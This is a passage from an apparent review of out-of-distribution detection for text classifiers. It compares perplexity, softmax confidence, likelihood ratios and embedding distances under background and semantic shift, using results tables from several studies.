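| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
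| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs and on all 20 additional pairs in an appendix, which differ in genre. The exception was MNLI to RTE. MNLI draws on many genres, so a language model trained on it may assign fairly low perplexity to RTE's sentences. The classifier's accuracy also fell by more than 8 points on this pair, so there was a drop in performance for MSP to detect.

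Perplexity separated SST-2 from IMDB almost perfectly, although both contain film reviews and differ mainly in length. It did much less well at separating IMDB from Yelp, where the topic changes but the reviews are still full-length. Its highest scores are therefore limited evidence that it detects changes in subject matter. Averaging over tokens removes the most direct effect of length, but length can still matter because a language model has more context for the later words of a long review than for any word in a short extract.

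MSP was more useful where the classifier's accuracy fell further. Across the 12 pairs, its AUROC correlated with the drop in accuracy at about 0.75, though the pairs reuse the same six datasets and so are not independent. From SST-2 to Yelp, accuracy rose slightly and MSP was little better than chance. From RTE to SNLI, accuracy rose by almost 7 points and MSP fell below chance, so the classifier was typically more confident about the unfamiliar texts. Arora and colleagues would expect this of a well-calibrated classifier, whose confidence matches how often it is right. A low AUROC for MSP on background shift is therefore partly a sign that the classifier is working. They suggest that adapting the classifier to the new domain may be a better response to such shifts than detecting them.

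### Varying the amount of each shift

Existing dataset pairs differ in many ways at once, so Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each shift themselves. For background shift, they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia text for the ID reviews and online comments for the OOD reviews. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the appended text grew longer, while MSP was less sensitive to the text's length. However, online comments often express approval or anger, so the added text may have been partly relevant to sentiment.

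The semantic shift experiment started with the 40 most common news categories as in-distribution (ID) and moved them to out-of-distribution (OOD) ten at a time. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected OOD headlines better as more categories moved, and its performance changed more than perplexity's. Moving categories also makes the classifier's task easier, because it has fewer labels to tell apart, so some of MSP's improvement could come from higher confidence on the remaining ID headlines rather than lower confidence on the OOD ones.

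They repeated two comparisons with models about three times as large. From IMDB to Yelp, MSP rose from 67.1% to 74.5% and perplexity fell from 77.9% to 75.5%, leaving them almost equal. On the news categories, little changed, with MSP at 79.1% and perplexity at 61.7%. They speculate that the larger classifier had learned to represent some of the background. If so, the cancellation describes real classifiers less well as they grow, but a single background pair can't establish that.

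### Examples written to cause mistakes

Researchers also write "challenge" test sets to expose particular weaknesses of a model. Arora and colleagues tried both detectors on eight of these sets, classing each as a background or semantic shift. They gave the IMDB classifier the edited reviews with reversed sentiment, and gave the other seven sets to a classifier trained on MNLI's sentence pairs.

| What the examples contain | Class of shift | Perplexity | MSP |
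|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with reversed sentiment | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Antonyms that make similar sentences contradict each other | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| Reasoning about numbers | Semantic | 27.5% | 75.8% |
| Template sentences that share words but do not follow (HANS) | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Background | 44.5% | 60.5% |
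| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Background | 42.4% | 61.7% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% |
| One misspelled word in the first sentence | Background | 43.9% | 57.7% |

If perplexity suits background shift and MSP suits semantic shift, the type of shift should predict the better detector. It did so for 13 of the 14 ordinary pairs but only four of these eight challenge pairs. MSP did better on seven of the eight, though most of its scores are so close to 50%, the level of chance, that this means little. Arora and colleagues concluded that challenge examples are a different type of OOD data. Their classification of the pairs is also debatable. They count HANS as a background shift because of its unusual templates, but it was built around the relation between shared words and the label, which a classifier trained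 on MNLI may well use.

Spurious features explain why MSP does poorly. A classifier that relies on shared words confidently predicts "entailment" for HANS pairs, which have high word overlap even though the second sentence does not follow from the first. Under the four equations, word overlap is a semantic feature because it depends on the label in the training data, so the cancellation does not stop the classifier from using it.

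A generative classifier might help. It learns how probable each text is under each label, $p(x\mid y)$, and uses Bayes' rule to obtain the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that such classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones on benchmarks with realistic shifts, but leaves sentiment analysis for future work. Higher accuracy under a shift does not by itself make a classifier better at detecting that shift.

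The added phrases "and true is true" and "and false is not true" illustrate the second problem, **small shifts**. Four or five extra words barely change an average over the whole text. The shift is small only in its effect on that average, since the oracle, which only counts words, identified these examples almost perfectly (99.8% and 99.9%). Misspellings are harder to explain. A misspelled word should make a text less predictable, so an AUROC below 50% suggests that the two sets of sentences also differed in some other way.

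**Repetition** makes perplexity misleading. Suppose a language model gives each of a sentence's 15 tokens a probability of 1/20, so that the perplexity is 20. Add "and true is true" once, again at 1/20 per token, and the perplexity stays at 20. Now add it four more times. Because the phrase has already appeared, the model might give each of these 16 tokens a probability of 0.9. The perplexity then drops to about 5, and the strangest text in the collection looks the most familiar. The same happens in the antonym examples, where the second sentence repeats most of the first. A developer who anticipated this could exploit an error as consistent as the 4.5% there by having the detector also reject texts with unusually low perplexity.

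Larger models may not solve this problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to measure the perplexity of text from altered language models. The results did not match a separate measure of coherence, and the paper suggests that highly repetitive text gets a low perplexity even when it is a poor answer. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that language models learn a general skill of copying from the preceding text, and that their training data contain a lot of repetition. A better language model may therefore also predict repeated phrases better.

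### Likelihood ratios on text

Dividing a text's probability by the probability a background model gives it should make the score less sensitive to background. Ren and colleagues proposed this method for DNA, and Gangal and colleagues tested it on requests to assistants. They collected ROSTD, a set of 4,590 requests not supported by an assistant with functions like alarms and weather forecasts. Annotators studied examples of each supported intent and then wrote requests that fit none of the intents, such as "fix a pot of coffee". For comparison, Gangal and colleagues withheld some of the intents in SNIPS. The table gives AUROC and the type of random word replacement used to train each background model.

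| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| Difference from label frequencies | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Plain probability | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Ratio, all words equally likely | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Ratio, words drawn by frequency | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Ratio, words drawn by square root of frequency | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Generative classifier, plain probability | 97.4% | 85.2% |
| Generative classifier, best ratio | 98.2% | 95.8% |

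MSP scored higher than plain probability on SNIPS but almost 25 points lower on ROSTD. It should have done better on both, since both datasets contain unknown intents, which are a semantic shift. One likely reason is that the ROSTD requests about coffee and Star Wars introduce new topics as well as new intents, whereas the withheld SNIPS requests come from the same collection as the rest.

The other reason is a flaw in MSP that has little to do with either shift. If an input gives the classifier no evidence for any label, each label's probability is, by Bayes' rule, its frequency in the training data. When one label covers 60% of the data, an uninformative request therefore gets an MSP of 60%, which looks moderately confident. Gangal and colleagues also used the same classifier with a score that measures how far its probabilities are from the label frequencies. This raised the AUROC on ROSTD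 from 70.8% to 95.8%, slightly above the AUROC of plain probability. It made little difference on SNIPS, where the labels are nearly balanced. MSP's poor result on ROSTD is thus mostly a failure of that score, not of classifier confidence in general.

They wrote that the likelihood ratio always beat plain probability. Measured by AUROC, it did on SNIPS, but on ROSTD two of the three ratios from the ordinary language model did slightly worse than plain probability. The large gain on SNIPS fits the theory, because the withheld intents share most of their background with the others, so the division has more background to remove.

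Their best results came from a generative classifier, which can also serve as a detector. Summing its joint probability of text and label over all the labels gives the probability of the text, $p(x)=\sum_y p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, so the score uses the labels as well as the information in the rest of the text. Their classifier was an LSTM. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) has since compared generative and ordinary text classifiers built on transformers, the architecture of current language models, across nine datasets.

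### Larger language models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are very small by current standards. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, computed MSP with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In their version, the model writes the name of the label, and MSP is computed from the probabilities of the first token of each possible name. They trained the model on half of the banking intents in CLINC150 and used the other half as OOD. MSP reached an AUROC of 93.6% with the smallest LLaMA model, compared with 67.0% for a large version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa tended to confuse similar requests, for example treating "what are my bills this month" as a question about a bank balance.

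RoBERTa and LLaMA differ in how they were trained as well as in size. RoBERTa learned through an added classification layer, while LLaMA learned by generating the label. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA a classification layer too, all their detectors did worse. Training on the intents also mattered a great deal. Without it, MSP reached only 72.0% with the smallest model and 82.3% with the largest.

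These results suggest that confidence has become a much better detector of new classes, but they don't establish how well it detects background shift. Liu and colleagues excluded IMDB when SST-2 was the familiar dataset, because both are for sentiment analysis. Their other comparisons paired SST-2 with datasets for different tasks, which changed both the background and the labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after further training. With posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as ID and SST-2 as OOD, a text's plain probability had an AUROC of 0.8%, which means it ranked almost every pair of texts in the wrong order. The ratio of the two models' probabilities scored 100%. They attribute the 0.8% to length, since the posts are much longer than SST-2's review extracts. Perplexity corrects for length and should avoid most of this problem, so the result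 is not evidence against it.

Length may also have helped the ratio, because further training makes each word of a typical post more probable and the ratio adds up these gains over the whole post without averaging. But the ratio also beat plain probability on short requests, where length matters less, scoring 99.4% against 96.0% on ROSTD. An earlier comparison using GPT-2 had found the ratio worse than a competing method, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the model's small size. In their own tests, however, increasing the size beyond 7 billion parameters made little difference, and the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on CLINC150.

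Perplexity can also fail when it is measured on text the model itself wrote. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained a summarisation model on XSUM, a collection of BBC news, and tried to detect unfamiliar articles from the perplexity of the model's summaries. The AUROC was 82.6% for Reddit posts and 77.9% for chat dialogues, but 52.9% for Newsroom, a collection of articles from other news outlets, and 41.7% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They mention an earlier finding that such models, given a CNN article, often produce the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted". Such a sentence can have very low perplexity even though it summarises nothing, which may partly explain why perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

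A language model can also detect unsupported requests without a detector score if its instructions list the supported intents and allow it to answer "out of scope". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested this on CLINC150 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received no training on the intents. Haiku caught 85.6% of unsupported requests, while RoBERTa, which was trained on examples with "out of scope" as an extra label, caught 58.1%. However, RoBERTa chose the right intent for 96.0% of supported requests, compared with 89.2% for Haiku. The reported recall and F1 scores also imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, compared with about 84% of Haiku's. RoBERTa thus rejected fewer requests overall, and a different threshold might have narrowed the gap in unsupported requests caught.

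## How embedding distance responds before and after fine-tuning

A model like RoBERTa first learns to predict missing words in a large collection of unlabelled text (pre-training), then trains further on the labelled texts of one task (fine-tuning). A developer can measure embedding distance after either stage. Pre-trained embeddings tend to group texts by domain, which helps detect background shift, while fine-tuned embeddings group them by class, which helps detect semantic shift.

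### From domain clusters to class clusters

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors and grouped the sentences into five clusters without using the source labels. They then labelled each cluster with its most common source and counted the sentences whose source matched the label. With BERT, the model that RoBERTa is based on, 87.7% matched, compared with 79.1% for RoBERTa and 53.7% for word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

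The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens compared with 20.5 for the whole collection, and many of the mistakes were reasonable. A subtitle about a "high priest of the boars" was placed with the Koran verses. Of the 597 sentences wrongly placed with the software manuals, 340 contained numbers. Sentences wrongly placed with the subtitles often contained questions or personal pronouns, as conversation does. The clusters therefore reflect topic, formatting and style, so a detector that uses these embeddings will respond to a change in any of them.

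*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured how fine-tuning rearranges the clusters. In RoBERTa's pre-trained embeddings of 20 Newsgroups, the averages of two classes were typically 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own class average. The classes overlapped almost completely in a single cluster. After one pass of fine-tuning on the labelled posts, the class averages were about 91 degrees apart, and a typical post was about 20 degrees from its own class average.

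Uppaal and colleagues think fine-tuning can make unfamiliar domains harder to detect because it splits the single cluster of in-domain texts into separate class clusters. Before fine-tuning, a text from another domain lies outside the single cluster. Afterward, it often falls between the class clusters it most resembles. *Trust The Typical* (2026) still gives this explanation, and calls it a paradox that the fine-tuning required for a task degrades the structure used for detection.

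Fine-tuning can shrink a direction in the embeddings without changing Mahalanobis distance, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales every direction by its normal spread. Suppose one direction in the flight assistant's embeddings reflects how formal a request is. Ordinary requests have a variance of 1 along it, and a booking request written like a legal letter lies 5 units from the average, so its squared distance is $5^2/1=25$. If fine-tuning shrank the whole direction tenfold, the gap would be 0.5 and the variance 0.01, so the squared distance would still be $0.5^2/0.01=25$. Detection gets worse only if the gap shrinks more than the normal spread does. With a gap of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for example, the squared distance is 1, which is typical of an ordinary request.

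Fine-tuning can increase distance along a direction that separates intents. A meal-voucher request might be 1 unit from the nearest class average before fine-tuning and 5 units away afterward, because the training has moved apart requests that differ in what the traveller wants.

### Eight pairs of datasets

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of embedding on four background shifts and four semantic shifts, using RoBERTa with 110 million parameters. Two background shifts were between SST-2 and IMDB, one in each direction. The other two were between tweets and Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, for a classifier that labels texts as toxic or non-toxic. The semantic shifts came from two news datasets with withheld classes and from two assistants that received unsupported requests.

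The table gives FPR95, for which lower is better. The two right-hand columns use Mahalanobis distance.

| ID → OOD | Average tokens, ID and OOD | Perplexity | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 19 and 230 | 64.7% | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 230 and 19 | 7.3% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets → Jigsaw | 17 and 68 | 94.5% | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw → tweets | 68 and 17 | 96.8% | 73.7% | 96.3% |
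| **Background average** | | 65.8% | 29.9% | 81.0% |
| HuffPost, withheld classes | 30 and 29 | 93.5% | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AG News, withheld classes | 23 and 21 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 7 and 7 | 87.0% | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150, unsupported requests | 8 and 9 | 97.4% | 73.3% | 12.3% |
| **Semantic average** | | 93.4% | 70.7% | 33.9% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on every background pair and better on every semantic pair. Nearest-neighbour distance gave nearly the same averages, which rose after fine-tuning from 28.7% to 81.0% on background pairs and fell from 63.9% to 32.8% on semantic pairs.

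The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size and the detector's absolute performance depend heavily on the task. With pre-trained embeddings, the detector accepted less than 1% of unfamiliar film reviews on average, but 59% of unfamiliar texts in the toxicity pairs. With fine-tuned embeddings, it accepted about 7% of unsupported requests and 61% of headlines from withheld news classes. A developer who knew only whether a shift was background or semantic could not predict from these averages whether a detector would be usable.

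Perplexity did badly on both toxicity pairs. With tweets as the familiar texts, its AUROC was only 34.6%, so it usually ranked the Wikipedia comments as more familiar than the tweets. Tweets may be hard to predict even for a language model trained on them. With the comments as the familiar texts, its AUROC was 84.4% but its FPR95 was 96.8%, probably because a small share of the comments have extremely high perplexity. A threshold that accepts 95% of the comments has to be high enough to include some of these, so it also accepts nearly all the tweets.

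### Length as a confound

All four background pairs differ greatly in text length, while no semantic pair differs by more than two tokens on average. An IMDB review is about twelve times as long as an SST-2 extract, so word count alone could probably separate the two collections well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat length as one of the general text properties that pre-trained embeddings capture.

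Length is a background feature, since it does not decide whether a review is positive. But near-perfect detection of IMDB reviews is weak evidence of how the same detector would handle book reviews of the same length as the film reviews it was fitted to. Length also partly confounds the comparison between the two types of shift, because some pairs differ in length and others do not.

Other results suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Posts in 20 Newsgroups average 289 tokens, close to IMDB's 230, yet Uppaal and colleagues found that pre-trained embeddings separated the two almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 1.2% for Mahalanobis distance. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and task, so this comparison does not isolate background shift. A more direct check would be to cut the IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2's extracts and repeat the test.

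### What the embeddings lose during fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning removes, Chen and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a given property from the embeddings alone. One probe predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which requires information about word order. Each had 100,000 training examples. They applied the probes to copies of RoBERTa saved at successive points during fine-tuning on SST-2.

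As fine-tuning went on, the classifier's accuracy on sentiment tended to rise, while the accuracy of both probes fell. The AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell with them. Neither length nor word order is the thing the sentiment labels reward directly, so the training has little reason to preserve them. (Word order does matter for negation, but a classifier can label most short reviews without it.)

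This is a correlation during training, and many other properties of the embeddings were also changing. The length probe also measures nearly the same thing as the detection test, because the two collections differ so obviously in length. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three ways of fine-tuning that should preserve more of the original embeddings. If lost information causes the problem, these should reduce it.

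Three changes to fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 on background shift from 81.0%. An optimiser designed to limit forgetting lowered it to 78.4%, and a higher learning rate for the classification layer lowered it to 76.2%. Training the classification layer alone before training the whole network lowered it the most, to 60.3%, but raised the figure for semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%. All three results on background shift were still far above the 29.9% for pre-trained embeddings without fine-tuning.

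A different training objective came closer. It adds a term that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart to a set distance. With it, the average FPR95 was 51.7% on background shift and 37.6% on semantic shift. But most of the gain was on film reviews. When the familiar texts were Wikipedia comments, the detector still accepted 96.9% of tweets.

### Combining the two distances

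Since developers rarely know which kind of shift will arrive, Chen and colleagues proposed using both sets of embeddings. Their score, GNOME, averages the two Mahalanobis distances after putting them on a common scale. Write $M_{\text{pre}}$ and $M_{\text{ft}}$ for the squared distances in the pre-trained and fine-tuned spaces, and $m$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts. Then

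$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac12\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

To see why the scaling matters, suppose film reviews have an average distance of 700 with a standard deviation of 20 in the pre-trained space, and an average of 800 with a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned space.

| Text | Pre-trained distance | Fine-tuned distance | Plain average | Scaled average |
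|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book review | 800 | 820 | 810 | 2.55 |
| Unusual film review | 700 | 1,100 | 900 | 0.75 |

The book review is 5 standard deviations from normal in the pre-trained space, but this has little effect on the plain average because the fine-tuned distances vary much more. Scaling the distances before averaging them restores the right order. In the experiments, average FPR95 without scaling rose from 36.9% to 44.0% on background shift but fell from 36.1% to 33.3% on semantic shift.

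With scaling, GNOME's averages of 36.9% and 36.1% are slightly worse than the best result for each type of shift, but no other method did reasonably well on both. GNOME needs one extra pass through the original model for every input. Using the same computation to run more fine-tuned models helped much less. Even averaging over five of them gave an FPR95 of 80.6% on background shift, presumably because each had discarded much the same information.

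GNOME cannot use information that is missing from both sets of embeddings. It still accepted 85.9% of tweets as familiar when the familiar texts were Wikipedia comments, and more than 60% of headlines from withheld classes in both news datasets.

The results also depend on the model. On background shift, pre-trained embeddings from BERT or a larger version of RoBERTa had an FPR95 of about 60%, twice the 29.9% for the smaller RoBERTa. Fine-tuning made background detection worse and semantic detection better with all three models, so this trade-off is better established than the smaller RoBERTa's low FPR95.

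The results also depend on how a model's token vectors are combined into one embedding. Chen and colleagues mainly used the vector of a special token at the start of the text. When they instead averaged all the token vectors from the first and last layers, the pre-trained model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. Some of the apparent weakness of pre-trained embeddings on new classes therefore comes from using the start-token vector.

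### New sources and withheld classes

Uppaal and colleagues concluded that detecting texts from a different source does not require fine-tuning. They used posts from 20 Newsgroups as ID and sentence pairs from RTE, the inference dataset, as OOD. Pre-trained RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best of their fine-tuned versions. It also reached 0% on five of the six other OOD collections they tested against 20 Newsgroups; the exception was IMDB.

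Withheld classes from the same source gave the opposite result. Uppaal and colleagues divided the HuffPost news categories into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and measured these AUROCs:

| Detector | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 87.7% |

The gap between the two detectors before fine-tuning suggests that pre-trained embeddings contain information about news categories, but only locally. A sports headline may have other sports headlines as its nearest neighbours even though sports headlines lie well inside the cloud of news embeddings. Mahalanobis distance misses this detail because it describes the cloud by its class averages and overall spread.

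Both nearest-neighbour figures are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, who used headlines from the same source and got 65.9% before fine-tuning and 84.8% after. The choice of classes may explain part of the difference. Uppaal and colleagues kept near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together, either both as known classes or both as new ones, which removes some of the cases in which a new class is nearly the same as a known one.

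They also measured detection after each epoch, or pass through the training data. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 99.6% before fine-tuning to 95.1% after one epoch and 89.3% after ten. The classifier's accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 93.9% over the last nine epochs, so stopping after the first would have kept detection stronger with almost no loss of accuracy. Stopping then would have lost more accuracy on 20 Newsgroups, where it rose from 79.1% to 85.8% over the same nine epochs.

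Freezing the pre-trained network and training only a classification layer preserves the embeddings, but on 20 Newsgroups this reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs. A developer who wants both accuracy and the original embeddings may do better to keep two copies of the model, as GNOME does.

### When fine-tuned embeddings detect background shift

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) found that a distance measured after fine-tuning can often detect a change of domain. Fine-tuning therefore does not remove all background information. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of three sets of reviews and compared eight detectors, including MSP and nearest-neighbour distance.

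| ID → OOD | MSP, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, AUROC | MSP, FPR95 | Nearest neighbour, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 85.3% | 97.8% | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 76.0% | 97.5% | 92.3% | 15.1% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 83.2% | 87.2% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 75.7% | 87.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 79.5% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 91.6% | 98.5% | 58.4% | 3.8% |

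Nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on every pair. One reason may be that MSP depends only on the probabilities of two labels, while the embedding has 768 numbers. Even after fine-tuning, these can retain information that isn't needed to separate the classes.

Much of the apparent conflict between Baran and colleagues' results and Chen and colleagues' comes from what each group compared. Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 81.0% on background shift after fine-tuning, but toxicity pairs raise that average, and Baran and colleagues had none. Baran and colleagues also did not test pre-trained embeddings, so their results show only that distance beats other detectors on a fine-tuned model. On SST-2 → IMDB, the two groups' FPR95s are almost the same, at 88.3% and 87.9%.

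The studies still disagree on IMDB → SST-2. Baran and colleagues report an FPR95 of 12.5%, Chen and colleagues report 56.8%, and Uppaal and colleagues report 74.1% after ten epochs. The most likely cause is that they used different versions of SST-2. The two studies with higher rates tested on a set of 1,821 extracts, with an average length of 19 tokens according to Chen and colleagues. Baran and colleagues tested on 20,000 extracts averaging only 9.5 words. Shorter fragments are presumably easier to tell from full-length reviews.

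Training length is a less convincing explanation. Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 epochs and kept the version with the best validation score, while Chen and colleagues trained for five. If longer training weakens detection, as Uppaal and colleagues found, Baran and colleagues should have had the worse results.

Detection also depends on which collection the detector is fitted to. A detector fitted to IMDB accepted 15.1% of Yelp reviews, but one fitted to Yelp accepted 74.9% of IMDB reviews. The difference between the two collections is the same either way, so the size of a background shift cannot by itself determine how detectable it is. Detectability also depends on which properties the classifier kept when it learned its task and on how varied its familiar texts are.

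Another detector in the comparison, ViM, combines the embedding with the classifier's logits. It had the best AUROC on IMDB → Yelp, at 98.4%, and on all the shifts between newsgroup topics. But when the classifier was trained on news headlines of about ten words, ViM accepted 86.5% of IMDB reviews as familiar, whereas nearest-neighbour distance accepted 0.2%. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts after training on short ones. A difference in length can therefore make a shift harder to detect with ViM even when it makes the shift easy to detect with nearest-neighbour distance.

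### Headlines made of shuffled words

Baran and colleagues also tested nonsense headlines, which they made by randomly shuffling words among all the headlines in each news category. They kept the number of headlines and the length of each. A shuffled sports headline contains about ten words from sports headlines, but the words come from different stories and make no sense together.

All eight detectors did poorly when the words came from the seven categories the classifier knew. Nearest-neighbour distance did best, with an AUROC of 67.6% and an FPR95 of 85.7%, while MSP had an AUROC of 59.0%. When the words came from unfamiliar categories, nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 88.7%, higher than its 80.1% on intact headlines from those categories. Baran and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still behaves much like a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words that occur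 but not their order.

The shuffled headlines fit neither type of shift well. There is no obvious semantic shift, because they do not belong to a new class and the words that indicate the category are as common as before. Calling them a background shift implies that the old labels still apply, but a string of sports words is not a sports story. Arora and colleagues' equations help little, because they require dividing features into those that decide the label and those that do not. Shuffling preserves each word's relation to the label but removes the sentence that gave the words meaning.

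Chen and colleagues' probes suggest that pre-trained embeddings might do better on this test, since they retain more information about word order. Perplexity should also be high for random strings of words. Baran and colleagues did not test either prediction.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with no more than a few hundred million parameters. Liu and colleagues measured distances in the embeddings of LLaMA models, which are about 60 to 600 times as large as the smaller RoBERTa. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 99% when the unfamiliar texts came from different datasets and tasks. For withheld banking intents, the AUROC rose from 89.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.1% with the 65-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the familiar intents raised the AUROC to 95.8%, about the same improvement as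 the increase in size gave.

Fine-tuning also did less harm to detection with LLaMA. The smaller LLaMA's AUROC on texts from other datasets was still above 99% afterward. The training method seems to be the reason, since detection got worse when LLaMA was given a classification layer like RoBERTa's. When LLaMA was trained to write the labels instead, familiar texts still clustered by class, but unfamiliar texts stayed clearly apart from those clusters.

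Liu and colleagues found that with LLaMA, the simpler cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, worked about as well as Mahalanobis distance. RoBERTa's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, so the angles between them provide little information. The average cosine similarity between requests in CLINC150 was 0.999 for RoBERTa and 0.47 for LLaMA. Cosine distance also needs no covariance matrix, which helps when data are scarce. With one training example per class, Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance, while cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 90%.

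The trend for new intents continues with more recent embeddings. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used the Qwen3 family of language models to measure the Mahalanobis distance to a single average of all the ID texts, without using their labels. The table gives AUROC. In the SST column, the familiar texts are film-review extracts and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections.

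| Pre-trained model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 95.1% |

Larger models were clearly better at detecting unsupported requests, but none beat BERT at detecting texts from other collections. Even on CLINC150, the largest model scored below Chen and colleagues' much smaller fine-tuned RoBERTa, which reached 97.6% but did have the intent labels.

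Barkley and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector that examines the local structure of the embeddings. On SST, the elaborate detector was 17.5 points worse with the smallest Qwen3 model but only 0.2 points worse with the largest. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as embeddings improve. *Text-ADBench* (2025), which compares 33 embeddings on each of its datasets, suggests something similar, since it found that past results can predict how well a method will do on a new dataset.

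Liu et al. and Barkley et al. did not repeat Chen et al.'s central comparison, which tests the same model before and after fine-tuning when the labels stay the same and only the background changes. Most of their unfamiliar collections differ from the familiar one in task as well as domain. Their results therefore show that large pre-trained models have become better at recognising new classes, but not whether a large fine-tuned classifier would detect a change from film reviews to book reviews.

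## How the choice of definition changes which detector looks best

### Three names for the same pair

Many experiments pair a familiar dataset with one built for a different task, and researchers disagree about what kind of shift this is. For example, a classifier that sorts 20 Newsgroups posts by topic might be given sentence pairs from RTE, an inference dataset. Uppaal and colleagues classify this as semantic shift. Chen and colleagues call it "cross-task", a third setting in which background and semantic shift occur together. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* excludes such cases as "task shift", because users usually know what a system is for and seldom send it input meant for another task. That assumption is plausible for a classifier that a company runs on its own reviews, but less so for an assistant open to the public.

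The name given to a shift affects what the results seem to prove. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 Newsgroups against seven other datasets, and Mahalanobis distance with pre-trained RoBERTa had an average FPR95 of 0.2%. Under the heading "semantic shift", this suggests that a model needs no fine-tuning to recognise new classes. Chen and colleagues used "semantic shift" for new classes within one task, such as withheld news categories, and with the same kind of detector and the same model their average FPR95 was 70.7%. When Uppaal and colleagues also withheld news categories, under the separate heading "same domain shift", their detector accepted 93.9% of the new headlines.

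The paper's title calls pre-trained models "near perfect" for *out-of-domain* detection, and its abstract limits the claim to shifts that involve a change of domain. The experiments support this limited claim, but not the broader one a reader might take from the title.

Chen and colleagues also tested 20 Newsgroups against datasets for other tasks, and pre-trained embeddings again did best, with an average FPR95 of 0.01%. From this result they inferred that non-semantic shift dominates in these pairs, the opposite of Uppaal and colleagues' label. The same result therefore can't also be evidence that pre-trained embeddings suit non-semantic shift.

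Mistakes about the names also appear in later work. *BARLE* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) justifies its focus on background shift partly by citing Arora and colleagues for the claim that semantic shift is rare in practice. Arora and colleagues made that claim about task shift, and elsewhere in the same paper they describe semantic shifts as "commonly occurring".

### How the mix of pairs sets the ranking

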